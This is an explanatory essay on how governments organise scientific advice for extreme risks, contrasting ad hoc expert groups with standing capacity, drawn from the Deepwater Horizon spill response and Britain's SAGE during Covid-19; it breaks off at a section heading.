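# Scientific and Technical Experts in Government on Extreme Risks: Ad Hoc Advice and Standing Capacity

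## How do governments get scientific advice about extreme risks?

Scientific advisers help ministers and officials understand technical questions before making decisions. Most of their work deals with routine matters such as medicines, food or air quality. A smaller part deals with extreme risks, which are hazards that could kill or harm people on a national or global scale and usually have little precedent. Common examples are pandemics, nuclear accidents, large volcanic eruptions and dangerous artificial intelligence (AI).

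Governments can assemble a temporary group of experts for a single crisis (an ad hoc body), keep a permanent group of part-time outside experts (a standing committee), or employ technical staff with their own data, tools and budget (in-house capacity). Few governments rely on only one of these. *Science Advice to Governments* (2023), a guide from the International Network for Governmental Science Advice (INGSA), links the variety of models to differences in political culture. Britain has had a government chief scientific adviser since 1964, and by 2003 it probably also had 100 to 200 scientific advisory bodies, according to a rough figure in UK Parliament's *Science in Policy* (2003). In *Future Directions for Scientific Advice in Whitehall*, Doubleday and Wilsdon (2013) liken the British system to an ecosystem in which the chief advisers attract the attention but work among civil service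 analysts, outside committees, academies and universities.

People disagree about how much of this expertise a government should keep permanently and how much it can safely bring in during an emergency. The answer depends partly on how extreme risks affect the usual process of giving advice.

### Why extreme risks strain ordinary advice

Some specialists use the term more narrowly. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reserves "extreme risks" for global catastrophes and for existential risks, which would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. No government has experience of an existential catastrophe, because by definition nobody recovers from one. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, uses the term for high-impact threats with global reach, including engineered pandemics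 and major accidents caused by AI in critical infrastructure. A nuclear accident that ruined one region of one country might not meet either definition. Governments would still handle it with much the same advisory system, which is a reason to prefer the wider sense.

The most obvious difficulty is that extreme events are rare. Gideon Henderson, then chief scientific adviser at Britain's environment department, told the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee (2021) that flooding happens very frequently, though at differing levels. Flood forecasters therefore soon learn whether a forecast was right and can spot a bad model. Someone who plans for pandemics may wait most of a career to find out whether their work was right.

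A House of Lords (2023) debate showed how far too low an official estimate can be. Peers had heard beforehand that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths, but some 211,000 people had died by the time of the debate. The director of the government's civil contingencies secretariat had also assured them that other governments regarded Britain's risk assessment as a gold standard. Those governments had no more experience of such pandemics than Britain had, so their admiration did not show that its estimates were accurate.

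The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's ranking of threats by likelihood and impact, added to the problem by emphasising the next two years. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee that a future pandemic was inevitable but its date was unknown, so with a two-year outlook "you get the wrong answer". Henderson partly defended the short cycle, arguing that without a regular deadline officials may never settle on an assessment and act.

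Ordinary advisers also lack access to much of the relevant knowledge, because some of it is secret and some is held by companies. In UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, the same Lords committee urged the government to stop defaulting to secrecy in risk assessment because this had hampered preparedness. Vallance told the committee that industry often has great expertise that is harder to bring in than academic expertise, and gave the example of the Toddbrook dam emergency, which called for civil engineers. The problem is worse with AI, because private companies build the most capable systems and largely control who may examine them.

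### Five jobs that experts do

Scientific advice covers at least five jobs, and a body that does one of them well may be no use for another.

One job of government scientific advisers is to spot hazards before they arrive. Charlotte Watts, then chief scientific adviser at the British foreign ministry, told the Lords committee that staff followed Ebola outbreaks in Guinea and the Democratic Republic of Congo and assessed Britain's exposure. The Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, was building a similar system to monitor emerging technologies when Covid-19 interrupted the work. Offices that also handle current problems often have to put off long-term work like this.

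Assessment means judging how likely a suspected risk is and how much harm it could do. In Henderson's department, in-house specialists in flooding, animal and plant health, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards wrote many of the scenarios themselves, including the "reasonable worst case" that planners rely on. One scenario is seldom enough when several uncertainties interact. When Watts's team was planning for the course of Covid-19 abroad, it set out a plausible best case, a plausible worst case and a range between them, and varied these by region and income group. It then asked outside scientists to test the assumptions.

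Advisers come closer to the decision when they advise on options. The UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024), the rulebook for Britain's emergency science group, provides for papers that list possible technical solutions with their advantages, drawbacks, costs and logistical limits. Advisers should also report how far experts agree, why they disagree and how uncertain they are, but they do not choose between the options. A choice between, say, closing schools and accepting more infections involves values as well as facts, and INGSA warns that appeals to facts cannot resolve a conflict of values.

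Some experts do the technical work themselves: they run the laboratory that identifies a pathogen, measure radiation or inspect an industrial plant. Civil Service World's *Bring science and engineering in early* describes British government scientists working in laboratories, regulators and operational posts as well as in policy teams. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) also test AI models themselves. A committee that meets once a month cannot do this kind of work because it has no instruments, though it can read the results.

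The remaining job, challenging official assumptions, is the hardest to find a place for. Departmental chief scientific advisers told the Lords committee that challenge was a central part of their role. In 2019 they had raised concerns that the NSRA dealt poorly with risks that set off other risks, ranked malicious and accidental threats together, and scored sudden and slow-growing dangers differently. These concerns came too late to influence the edition just finished. Vallance said this was because people find an objection harder to accept the later it comes in the process.

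Outsiders don't face pressure to agree with colleagues, but they struggle to get a hearing. Lord Triesman, a member of the committee, reported that specialist academics found it very hard to get in and challenge anything. Henderson answered that he did not know why and pointed to several routes, including emails from people who had thought of something his department might have missed. Accepting emails is a weak safeguard against groupthink, but his department also had a Science Advisory Council and could convene outside specialists on particular questions.

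The coronavirus estimate shows why it is worth keeping horizon scanning, assessment and challenge separate. Britain already ranked pandemics in the top tier of national risks, so more horizon scanning would not have helped. The error was in the assessment of one kind of pandemic, and no challenge corrected it in time.

### The main arrangements

Seven arrangements cover most of what governments do. The entries on secrecy and speed are rules of thumb, and individual bodies depart from them.

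| Arrangement | Permanence | Who employs the experts | Access to secrets | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc group | Ends with the crisis or question | Mostly universities and companies | Little, unless members already hold clearance | Slow to start, because officials must first find the members |
| Standing committee | Permanent, with fixed terms for members | Mostly universities and companies; members serve part-time | Varies by committee | Quick on its own subject, slower beyond it |
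| Chief scientific adviser | Permanent post, changing holder | The department, often after a career elsewhere | Usually high | Same day for a first view |
| Research agency | Permanent | The state | High in defence, lower elsewhere | Fast where staff and equipment already exist |
| In-house technical unit | Lasts as long as ministers support it | The department | High for cleared staff | Fast |
| Contracted institute | Long-term contract | A non-profit body or university | High where the contract covers secret work | Fast within the contract; new tasks need agreement |
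| Reserve | Permanent roster, occasional service | An outside employer until call-up | Depends on earlier vetting | Days, if vetting and contracts are ready |

Henderson's civilian department drew on the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a British research agency, as well as on its own agencies. AISI is an in-house technical unit, and responsibility for it moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, when ministers broke up the science department in July 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The best-known contracted institutes are the American federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which non-profit organisations or universities run for the government under long-term contracts. Chief scientific advisers have spread beyond the traditional science ministries, and the UK government's *Chief Scientific Advisers* now lists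 one for national security.

No row of the table is best in every column. A university professor on an ad hoc group may know the latest research better than any government employee but lack clearance to see the intelligence that makes the question urgent. The UK government handles this by having a few members with high-level clearance read the secret material, agree with intelligence staff on what they can share, and pass that part to the rest. This works only if someone has arranged the clearances beforehand, and most of the group still bases its advice on only part of the secret material.

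### Between ad hoc and standing

Many advisory bodies lie somewhere between ad hoc and standing. Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), for example, has a permanent procedure but no permanent membership. The UK government has laid down in advance who activates it (COBR, the crisis committee of ministers and officials), who usually chairs it (the government chief scientific adviser) and which office normally supplies its secretariat. The responsible department should think beforehand about likely participants for a known risk, but the secretariat has to find participants for an unforeseen one after the emergency has begun. This allowed the government to use the same rules for the volcanic ash cloud of 2010 and the Salisbury attack of 2018, which needed quite different scientists.

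Vallance told the Lords committee that, before the current procedure, some chief scientific advisers gave ministers their personal advice, and it was very unclear how outside views had entered it. Fixed rules help with that even when the people involved are new, but they do less to prevent delay. The UK government acknowledges that it is difficult to assemble eminent experts quickly, and notes that SAGE relies largely on their goodwill, with expenses covered and other costs subject to a business case. To reduce delay, the chief scientific adviser can call a "precautionary SAGE" before COBR meets. An existing standing committee can also become SAGE if it has the right range of experts, or serve as one of its sub-groups. The Institute for Government's *Government and academia* describes how, during Covid-19, SAGE drew on a standing group of disease modellers and an ad hoc group of behavioural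 scientists at the same time.

The "college of experts", which five central British departments had adopted by mid-2026, is another intermediate form. It is a standing roster of experts who answer questions in their own field. In some departments, members are unpaid and serve about five days a year. A college resembles a reserve of experts, but five days a year would be too little in an emergency. Supposedly permanent bodies can also turn out to be temporary. The British government set up an AI Council in 2019, but it stopped meeting in 2023 when the science department shifted towards ad hoc advice.

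So we learn rather little from a body's label, and more from knowing which of its parts exist before the emergency: the rules, people, clearances, data, equipment and money. Planners most easily forget the data. After enormous difficulty getting figures at the start of the pandemic, Vallance wrote to the deputy national security adviser to propose that officials settle certain points for every risk on the register. He told the Lords committee that they should know what data an emergency would require, who owns the data, how they would reach the people who need them, whether different sets would fit together, and what analysis would make them usable. A government could do all of this without employing more scientists, but it would need people who understood the hazard well enough to know what to ask for.

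### The expertise needed to use expertise

Engineers call an organisation an "intelligent customer" if it knows enough to ask outside experts the right question and to judge the answer. Suppose a nuclear power station hires a contractor to replace a cooling pump. Someone at the station has to recognise that the pump needs replacing, specify what the new one must withstand, set the standard of work, supervise the job and decide whether to accept the result. If nobody there can do these things, the contractor is in effect judging its own work, and the station remains responsible for an installation its staff do not understand.

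Those steps follow the definition in *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, wrote to guide its inspectors. ONR considers that decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to several accidents and troubled projects, including the Buncefield oil depot explosion of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. It prefers intelligent customers to be direct employees where possible, but a contractor who trains and works within the operator's own arrangements can fill the role, as long as the competence stays inside the organisation and under its control.

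Government departments need much the same abilities. In 2003 the UK Parliament, drawing on the British cattle disease crises, said that a department must be able to recognise when it needs advice, frame the question, commission good work, reach a broad range of experts, review their advice critically and respond proportionately. The later steps failed in the case of BSE, or "mad cow disease". One of the agriculture ministry's own scientific committees had revealed important uncertainties about the disease, but the ministry understated them. The committee had done its work, and the fault lay with the ministry. It may not have been only a failure to understand the advice, since a ministry can understand its advisers perfectly and still prefer to reassure the public.

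By then British departments had spent some 30 years separating themselves from the laboratories that did their research, and had given up the distinct career path for government scientists. Lord Oxburgh, a geologist, argued in a Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Research*, 2011) that departments had therefore lost much of their ability to be intelligent customers. He said this was why successive government chief scientific advisers put such weight on having a counterpart in each department.

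A theory from the study of business suggests that one well-chosen adviser cannot fill the gap. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave that name to a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Their reasoning starts with individual memory. People learn by attaching new facts to old ones, so those with more relevant knowledge take in more new information. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. A short briefing is a poor substitute for such a background, because people build up skill at a type of problem over many attempts.

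An organisation has to share knowledge internally as well as acquire it. Many rely on a "gatekeeper", who follows outside research and explains it to colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal saw two weaknesses in this. Colleagues without some background in the subject cannot use even a good explanation. Also, when a technology is changing fast in uncertain directions, nobody can tell in advance which part of the organisation will need a given piece of news, so a single gatekeeper may miss it. A lone chief scientific adviser is a gatekeeper of this kind. Doubleday and Wilsdon cite a similar warning from the policy analyst Geoff Mulgan that simply putting an eminent scientist into a department may have little effect.

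According to the theory, doing its own research also helps a firm understand research done elsewhere. A firm that neglects a field early may be unable to catch up later, partly because it fails to recognise which developments matter. If the same holds for governments, a ministry without AI specialists would have difficulty recognising that it needed them.

Cohen and Levinthal's argument may not fully apply to governments, because they wrote about companies, which compete to innovate and learn from their sales whether they have succeeded. A ministry preparing for a catastrophe has no such signal. The part of the argument based on human memory should still apply, but the predictions about investment are less likely to. The theory also implies limits to relying on insiders, because a team that shares one specialised language may grow so comfortable with it that it stops taking in outside knowledge.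 Research on project groups found that members had less contact with outsiders the longer they had worked together. Permanent staff who do not keep working with outsiders can therefore lose the ability to absorb outside knowledge, which was the reason to hire them.

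## What goes wrong when experts are called in only after a crisis begins?

Cohen and Levinthal's theory predicts that any organisation will have trouble bringing in knowledge it has never had. The United States government tried this in 2010 during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The accident killed 11 people and damaged only one region, so it does not meet most definitions of an extreme risk. But nobody had a quick, proven way to stop a blown-out well a mile under the sea, and the company responsible for the well held most of the relevant knowledge.

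### The Deepwater Horizon spill

On 20 April 2010, the Macondo well, which the oil company BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, blew out and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon rig. Oil escaped for 87 days. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, reconstructs the effort to stop the leak, partly from confidential interviews.

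The Minerals Management Service (MMS), a permanent agency, was the only federal body responsible for understanding deepwater wells, but it had at most five people in Houston, where BP ran its response. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of BP's engineering meetings. MMS staff checked BP's procedures for safety hazards and compliance with regulations, but they did not try to judge whether the procedures were likely to work or to propose alternatives. When senior officials asked two MMS employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company. BP employees sometimes supervised Coast Guard responders, according to the Commission text archived by IADC, a trade association for drilling contractors.

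In early May BP lowered a 98-ton dome towards the larger of two leaks, hoping to funnel the oil up to a ship. It had told the Interior Department that the chance of success was "Medium/High". Experts elsewhere in the industry expected the dome to fail because methane from the well would combine with cold seawater to form an icy slush and clog it. The slush formed before BP could put the dome in place. No government official had closely examined BP's plan for preventing the slush.

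On 10 May, 20 days after the blowout, President Obama told his energy secretary, the Nobel prize-winning physicist Steven Chu, to form a scientific team. Chu telephoned several prominent scientists the next day, and they met BP in Houston at 6:30 the following morning. The group included an MIT engineer with more than sixty patents, a former head of petroleum engineering at Berkeley, and Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb and later helped put out Kuwait's oil fires. Engineers from three national laboratories were already helping at BP's headquarters.

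The government found the experts in two days but took more than a month to make full use of them. Many first had to learn deepwater petroleum engineering, and neither Chu's team nor the laboratories had a formal place in the chain of command. The laboratory engineers worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's building and MMS staff on the third. One MMS employee who was there from late April to early July had no idea what the engineers were doing. BP supplied data only when asked, so officials had to know what to request. The Coast Guard did not formally require BP to submit every containment decision for government review until 19 June, 60 days after the blowout.

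### How much oil was escaping?

For a month, the official estimate of the Deepwater Horizon leak was 5,000 barrels of oil a day (a barrel is about 159 litres). *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a staff draft from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, traces this figure to an unrequested one-page email from a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). He had judged by eye how fast oil was leaving the broken pipe. He assumed an opening 40 centimetres across, a speed of 15 centimetres a second and a mixture that was half oil, which gives roughly 5,100 barrels a day. He thought the speed might be anything from 7 to 30 centimetres a second, and that range alone gives estimates from about 2,400 to over 10,000 barrels a day. He also left out a second leak. He called the figure very rough and meant it as a warning that the previous official estimate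 of 1,000 barrels a day was far too low.

On 12 May BP released thirty seconds of video, and within a day three outside scientists had produced much higher estimates. Timothy Crone, a marine geophysicist at Columbia University, compared the brightness of points along the plume to estimate its speed. Steven Wereley, a mechanical engineer at Purdue University, tracked the plume's billows by computer. Eugene Chiang, a Berkeley astrophysicist, based his estimate on the angle of the flow and the speed at which oil rises through seawater. BP replied that there was no way to estimate the flow accurately.

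The government then set up an ad hoc Flow Rate Technical Group, which included Wereley. The group's first published range was still low because it consisted only of members' minimum estimates. A few members had also produced maximum estimates, several above 50,000, but the group did not publish them.

| Date in 2010 | Source of estimate | Barrels of oil a day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Coast Guard and BP | Up to 1,000 |
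| 27 April | John Amos of the website SkyTruth, from satellite images | 5,000 to 20,000 |
| 28 April | Government, from the NOAA email | 5,000 |
| 1 May | Ian MacDonald, an oceanographer, from a Coast Guard map | 26,500 |
| 13 May | Crone, Chiang and Wereley, main leak only | 10,000 to 50,000 |
| 19 May | Wereley, both leaks | About 50,000 |
| 27 May | Flow Rate Technical Group | 12,000 to 25,000, as a minimum |
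| 10 June | Flow Rate Technical Group | 20,000 to 40,000 |
| 15 June | Flow Rate Technical Group with Chu's team | 35,000 to 60,000 |
| 2 August | Government scientific teams | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 |

The low official estimate of 5,000 barrels a day probably did the most harm in late May, when BP tried a "top kill", pumping heavy mud into the well to force the oil back down. The national laboratories had used that estimate to model the operation, but BP's head of engineering later said a top kill was unlikely to work if more than 15,000 barrels a day were flowing. Scientific American's *How Science Stopped BP's Gulf of Mexico Oil Spill* reports that Chu was unconvinced by BP's technical case. The operation went ahead and failed three times in three days.

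BP concluded that the mud had probably escaped sideways through damaged parts of the well. If so, capping the well might force oil out through the sea bed, where nobody could contain it, so BP and the government put off capping it. Several government scientists later told the National Commission's staff that the oil had more likely been flowing too fast for the mud to stop it. We can't say how many days the mistake delayed the capping, since officials would have had to investigate possible damage to the well in any case. Responders insist that the low estimates of the flow did not affect the clean-up at the surface, because they had planned for a worst case that turned out to be about right.

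BP's legal liability depended on how much oil had escaped, as Facing South's *Oil spill commission hits feds on flow rate, dispersant* (2010) reported, so the government had another reason not to rely on the company's figures.

### What improved once government scientists had data

After the top kill failed, BP's engineers met overnight to discuss it, partly behind closed doors, until an MMS director and a Coast Guard admiral walked in and said they had a right to be there. From then on, Chu's advisers made BP plan for worst cases that it had often ignored.

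BP's head of engineering complained that theoretical scientists think about risk differently from engineers and had slowed the work down. Some of the government's own laboratory engineers said they spent a lot of effort proving to the advisers that the advisers' ideas would not work. One example they gave was a pressure gauge, which the advisers wanted in a loose-fitting collection cap and which probably jammed. The inquiry's two staff papers disagree about this gauge. According to the paper on flow rates, the gauge's readings led to the first accurate official estimate, in mid-June.

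The next cap fitted tightly enough to shut the well, and the government had pressed BP to install two pressure gauges in it that were accurate to 2 pounds per square inch (psi). The old equipment had a single gauge, accurate only to 400 psi. Before closing the cap, the government and BP agreed how to respond to each range of readings. If the pressure stayed below 6,000 psi, the well was probably leaking underground and BP would reopen it within six hours. If the pressure was between 6,000 and 7,500 psi, the well could stay shut for 24 hours, and above 7,500 psi it could stay shut for the full 48-hour test.

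BP closed the cap on 15 July, and the pressure settled in the doubtful range, at just over 6,600. Chu's advisers met that afternoon and reached a consensus that oil was leaking into the rock and that BP should reopen the well. Garwin wondered whether it was already too late. But a Coast Guard admiral, Kevin Cook, reminded the decision-makers that the agreed rules allowed 24 hours. A scientist from the US Geological Survey had photographed the pressure curve with his phone and sent it to a colleague in California, Paul Hsieh. Overnight, Hsieh built a model showing that a partly emptied reservoir would produce that reading without a significant leak. The next morning BP also argued for keeping the well shut, and participants disagree about whose presentation counted for more. The cap stayed closed, and no more oil escaped.

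A panel of eminent temporary advisers had come close to restarting the spill. A career government scientist found a better explanation, but he needed accurate readings to do it, and he had the night to work only because officials had set the rules in advance.

### The arithmetic of delay

Late advice does most harm when the damage compounds. Suppose infections double every *d* days until a government acts. A delay of *t* days then multiplies the number of infections by 2^(*t*/*d*). A week's delay multiplies it by about 5 if infections double every three days, by 2 if they double every week, and by about 1.4 if they double every fortnight. The doubling time is uncertain early in an outbreak, so any claim about the harm done by a week's delay should be treated with some caution.

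The formula does not apply to harm that grows by about the same amount each week. The Macondo well leaked oil at a nearly constant rate, so each extra week added 370,000 to 435,000 barrels, less than a tenth of the eventual total of 4.9 million. The formula also overstates the growth of an epidemic once people start avoiding one another without being told to, or once the disease begins to run out of people to infect.

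A week's delay in advice also does not always delay action by a week. Ministers may hesitate anyway, or there may be nothing effective to do. BP's only dependable remedy was a relief well, which it expected to take about 100 days to drill. Chu's team could not have stopped the oil in April even if it had reached Houston the morning after the explosion.

### Other ways that late advice fails

A minister with a day to find experts will naturally start with people he knows or has heard of. One member of Chu's team worked at the laboratory Chu used to run, and another headed an agency in Chu's own department. They may well have been good choices, but nobody had time to look for better ones. According to Pielke in *Improve how science advice is provided to governments*, many governments gave little justification for their choice of experts during Covid-19. Pielke, who took part in a study of pandemic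 advice across almost 20 countries, suggests that career officials keep an up-to-date list of specialists before any emergency. This would help more with foreseeable crises than with unforeseeable ones.

The official who commissions advice also sets the question. In Houston, MMS asked whether BP's operations were safe and left it to BP to decide whether they would work. The same problem delayed measurement of the flow rate. On 1 May BP asked scientists at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution to examine the well, including its flow, but then cancelled to concentrate on the dome. When the team took measurements on 31 May, it found that 59,200 barrels a day were escaping. A body with its own remit might have insisted on measuring sooner. Some temporary groups can go beyond the questions they are given. Evidence & Policy Blog's *The forest or the trees* (2024), a review of research on Covid-19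 advisers, found that those in Italy, Switzerland and Bosnia Herzegovina also offered advice that nobody had requested, while Britain's main group could address only matters set by the government.

When a temporary group breaks up, its members take their experience with them. The National Commission observed in its 2011 final report that responders in the Gulf had used the same booms, skimmers and dispersants as after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill 21 years earlier. Lack of investment explains this at least as well as forgetting does. Governments can preserve some of what they learn by writing it down. *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* (McNutt, Camilli and colleagues, 2012), for example, records the measuring techniques. Governments can also build permanent advisory systems. Pielke reports that Japan entered the pandemic with a stronger advisory system because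 of the Fukushima nuclear accident. *The Servant of Two Masters* (Zollinger, 2026) describes how Switzerland set up a national network of scientific advisers after finding that it had integrated expertise poorly into its Covid-19 response.

There is less evidence about overload. Unpaid advisers still have their ordinary jobs, and they can become less willing to help if an emergency goes on for long. Chu's advisers came to Houston for the first meeting but took part mostly by conference call afterwards, leaving the engineers on site to investigate their suggestions. But a standing body that is too small has much the same problem, and the most overworked person in the Commission staff's account was a permanent MMS employee.

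Outside advisers also have little power to make anyone act on their advice. Chu was a cabinet member with the president's backing, and his team still lacked a formal role for weeks. Most advisers have far less influence. In January 2022, 13 of the 17 members of Poland's Medical Council resigned, protesting that the government was ignoring their Covid-19 recommendations. The prime minister abolished the council a week later and created a new one the same day.

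### Do governments want someone to blame?

Koppl, Pronin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bespoke scapegoats* that this weakness is part of what attracts governments to new advisory bodies. They asked why so many governments created such bodies for Covid-19 when they already had public health agencies. Drawing on research about blame, they argue that voters tend to notice losses more than gains, so politicians often care more about avoiding blame than winning credit. In ordinary times a national government can leave risky decisions to local authorities, but in a long national crisis voters expect it to act. It could deflect blame onto its permanent experts, but they might limit its choices or publicly blame it in return.

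According to this argument, an ad hoc body avoids both problems for four reasons. It is small, official and highly visible, so it is easy to blame. Ministers can create, dissolve and replace it at will, which gives its members a reason to be docile. Ministers also choose its members, and can pick experts who agree with one another. And because the members are experts, ministers can present the body as an outside authority that any responsible government must obey.

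Koppl and colleagues looked for this pattern in the United States, Britain, Italy, Poland, Uganda and Sweden, using official documents, news reports and published case studies. They chose Sweden as the exception because it relied on its existing public health agency. They attribute that reliance to Sweden's fragile coalition, which had tied itself to a 73-point agreement and had little use for freedom of action, and to a constitution that stops ministers from running agencies directly.

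The study cannot establish this theory. The six cases that illustrate its hypotheses also suggested them, which is why it calls its design exploratory. It infers motives largely from who benefited. It also says that Sweden's standing agency and its chief epidemiologist gave the government a convenient scapegoat. If a standing agency can take the blame too, the wish for a scapegoat does not explain why other governments created new bodies.

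The classification is also loose. Koppl and colleagues count Britain's SAGE as ad hoc, although its procedure is permanent and only its membership changes. Uganda's task force consisted largely of ministry representatives, so it is an odd example of a scientific body. Most importantly for the choice between ad hoc and standing advice, Koppl and colleagues did not measure performance, so we cannot tell from their study whether the new bodies gave worse advice than existing agencies would have.

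They recommend that legislatures vet the members of such bodies to ensure a broad range of views. Their Polish case shows the limits of this approach. The 29-member replacement council included social and economic experts and was more diverse than the old one, but they judge that it was probably less independent.

The later journal version, *Bespoke science* (2025), emphasises control, arguing that governments preferred ad hoc committees because they could choose the members, narrow the mandate and start again if necessary. This explanation is easier to defend, since a government may want control over advice without planning to blame anyone. Governments that don't set up new bodies can face the same temptation. Jarman, Falkenbach and colleagues (2024), in *From evidence to advice in France, Germany, and the UK*, found that politicians in all three countries had an incentive to prefer private,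 tailored advice.

A simpler explanation for the new bodies is that existing agencies could not do the job. Germany and the Netherlands had strong public health institutes, whereas countries with weaker advisory systems, such as Austria and Italy, relied mainly on new bodies, according to the Evidence & Policy Blog review. Even a good health institute may have no economists or education specialists. Italy set up a separate committee on the economic and social effects of the pandemic, although its advice had no direct effect on national decrees. France fits this explanation poorly, because it had a highly institutionalised public health system and still relied heavily on new bodies. Lack of capacity probably explains much of the pattern, and the wish for control may explain cases like France.

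### The case for ad hoc groups

A temporary group can fit the problem more closely than a permanent one. Crone had developed his method of measuring plumes to study hot springs on the sea floor. No government would have employed him for years in case an oil well burst, and none needed to, because he could apply the method within a day of seeing the video.

Outsiders can also bring ideas that the usual specialists have missed or dismissed. At the first meeting in Houston, Garwin suggested collecting oil through side pipes on the equipment above the well. From mid-June, this method handled up to 10,000 barrels a day. Having a permanent body would not have been enough on its own, because MMS was permanent but lacked the staff and confidence to challenge BP in this way.

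Temporary groups also cost less than standing ones. A full-time team for deepwater blowouts might wait decades for one, and its skills could decay in the meantime. But temporary groups are cheap partly because other institutions have already paid to train their members. Chu's deputy, Tom Hunter, had spent 43 years at Sandia National Laboratories, and Hsieh worked for the Geological Survey. A government without such institutions would have had far fewer experts to call on.

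The National Commission's staff suggested that the government employ more petroleum engineers and set up formal procedures for using outside experts. The government's calls with BP's competitors show why it needed the procedures. The calls had no agenda, and thirty or more people would join and talk over one another. One industry expert said he rarely had access to unpublished data, and that companies worried about the legal consequences of giving an opinion. On one call he spoke to Chu without realising it.

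## What did Britain's emergency science group show during Covid-19?

In Houston, Steven Chu's advisers had no settled place in the chain of command. Britain had tried to avoid that problem by writing SAGE's procedure in advance, and Covid-19 tested the procedure harder than anyone had planned for. SAGE first advised on the 2009 swine flu pandemic and had met for at least ten emergencies before 2020, most of them short. For Covid-19 it met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed. Those figures come from *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the second report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, which is chaired by Baroness Hallett, a retired judge.

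### How SAGE works

The government chief scientific adviser chooses SAGE's participants once COBR has activated the group or the adviser has called a precautionary meeting. In a health emergency, the chief medical officer for England co-chairs the group and suggests medical experts. In 2020 the chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, and the chief medical officer, Sir Chris Whitty, drew up the first list of participants with SAGE's secretariat, a team of civil servants from the Government Office for Science. Participants debate the evidence. Departmental officials attend as observers, who may ask a question or clarify a point but otherwise listen and report back to their departments.

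Officials also send SAGE its questions. Until May 2020 most came from the secretariat that serves COBR, and after that from a Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office. SAGE passes much of the detailed work to sub-groups. If ministers wanted to know how many hospital beds Covid-19 patients might need, for example, several university teams would model it separately, then compare and challenge one another's results in the modelling sub-group, SPI-M-O, before anything went to SAGE. Another sub-group, SPI-B, covered behavioural science. NERVTAG, a standing committee on new respiratory viruses, remained formally separate but also took questions from SAGE. Sub-groups could also start their own work, as SPI-M-O did for much of its research, so SAGE depended less on ministers' questions than its formal remit suggests.

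After each meeting the secretariat wrote minutes as a single agreed statement and, once the two chairs had approved them, sent them round government. Whitty said the aim was to give a central view of the science and indicate how widely opinion varied around it. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, estimated that reaching agreement took two days at most. Vallance and Whitty also briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in person.

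SAGE may advise only on scientific and technical matters, and its remit did not cover the economic effects of the disease or the restrictions. Its members rarely learned what became of their advice, because Vallance and Whitty were careful not to report the government's private discussions to them. This protected the scientists from political pressure, but James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, said that its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole".

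### From the first meeting to the lockdown

Britain's scientific advisers were meeting about the new virus two months before the lockdown began on 23 March 2020, so the government did not spend that time looking for scientists. NERVTAG held an extra meeting on 13 January, and Vallance called a precautionary SAGE meeting for 22 January, before Britain had a confirmed case.

The scientists lacked data. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, Britain could test few people and had no adequate way to track the virus's spread, so nobody knew how many people had caught it. By about 12 March the official count was only 590 cases and 10 deaths, according to Whitty's testimony in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *22 November 2023* (2023) transcript. Whitty thought people could not grasp how quickly such small numbers would become very large.

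The experts also underestimated how fast the virus was spreading, as key advisers later admitted, according to the BBC. They assumed that cases were doubling about every five or six days, when the true figure was probably nearer three. In a fortnight, 590 cases would grow to about 3,400 if they doubled every five and a half days, but to about 15,000 if they doubled every three.

Until mid-March the government planned to slow the epidemic without stopping it. Its scientists thought well-timed restrictions short of a lockdown could produce a manageable wave over the summer. Vallance has since said they were "wrong" to think they could control the epidemic so precisely.

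SPI-M-O did not examine lockdowns closely enough. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist in the group, told the Inquiry that its members were slow to model them in detail because he, for one, did not know whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers had not told the modellers what the government wanted to achieve or which measures it would rule out, so the modellers had to guess, and they were too cautious about what it would accept.

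By 13 March it was clear that Britain had several times more cases than officials had estimated, and that the existing plan could overwhelm the hospitals. The next day Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, worked on a new strategy at a whiteboard in Downing Street with the data scientist Ben Warner and others. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* includes a photograph of the meeting. On 16 March the government advised people to avoid social contact, and to isolate if they or anyone in their household had symptoms. A week later it required people by law to stay at home.

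In mid-March, ministers reorganised their committees and set up several Ministerial Implementation Groups. Vallance said it was less clear how scientific advice reached these groups, although it still went directly into meetings at Number 10. The government replaced the groups in May. SAGE had a written procedure for reporting to COBR, but it was little help once ministers were making decisions elsewhere.

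### What the Inquiry concluded

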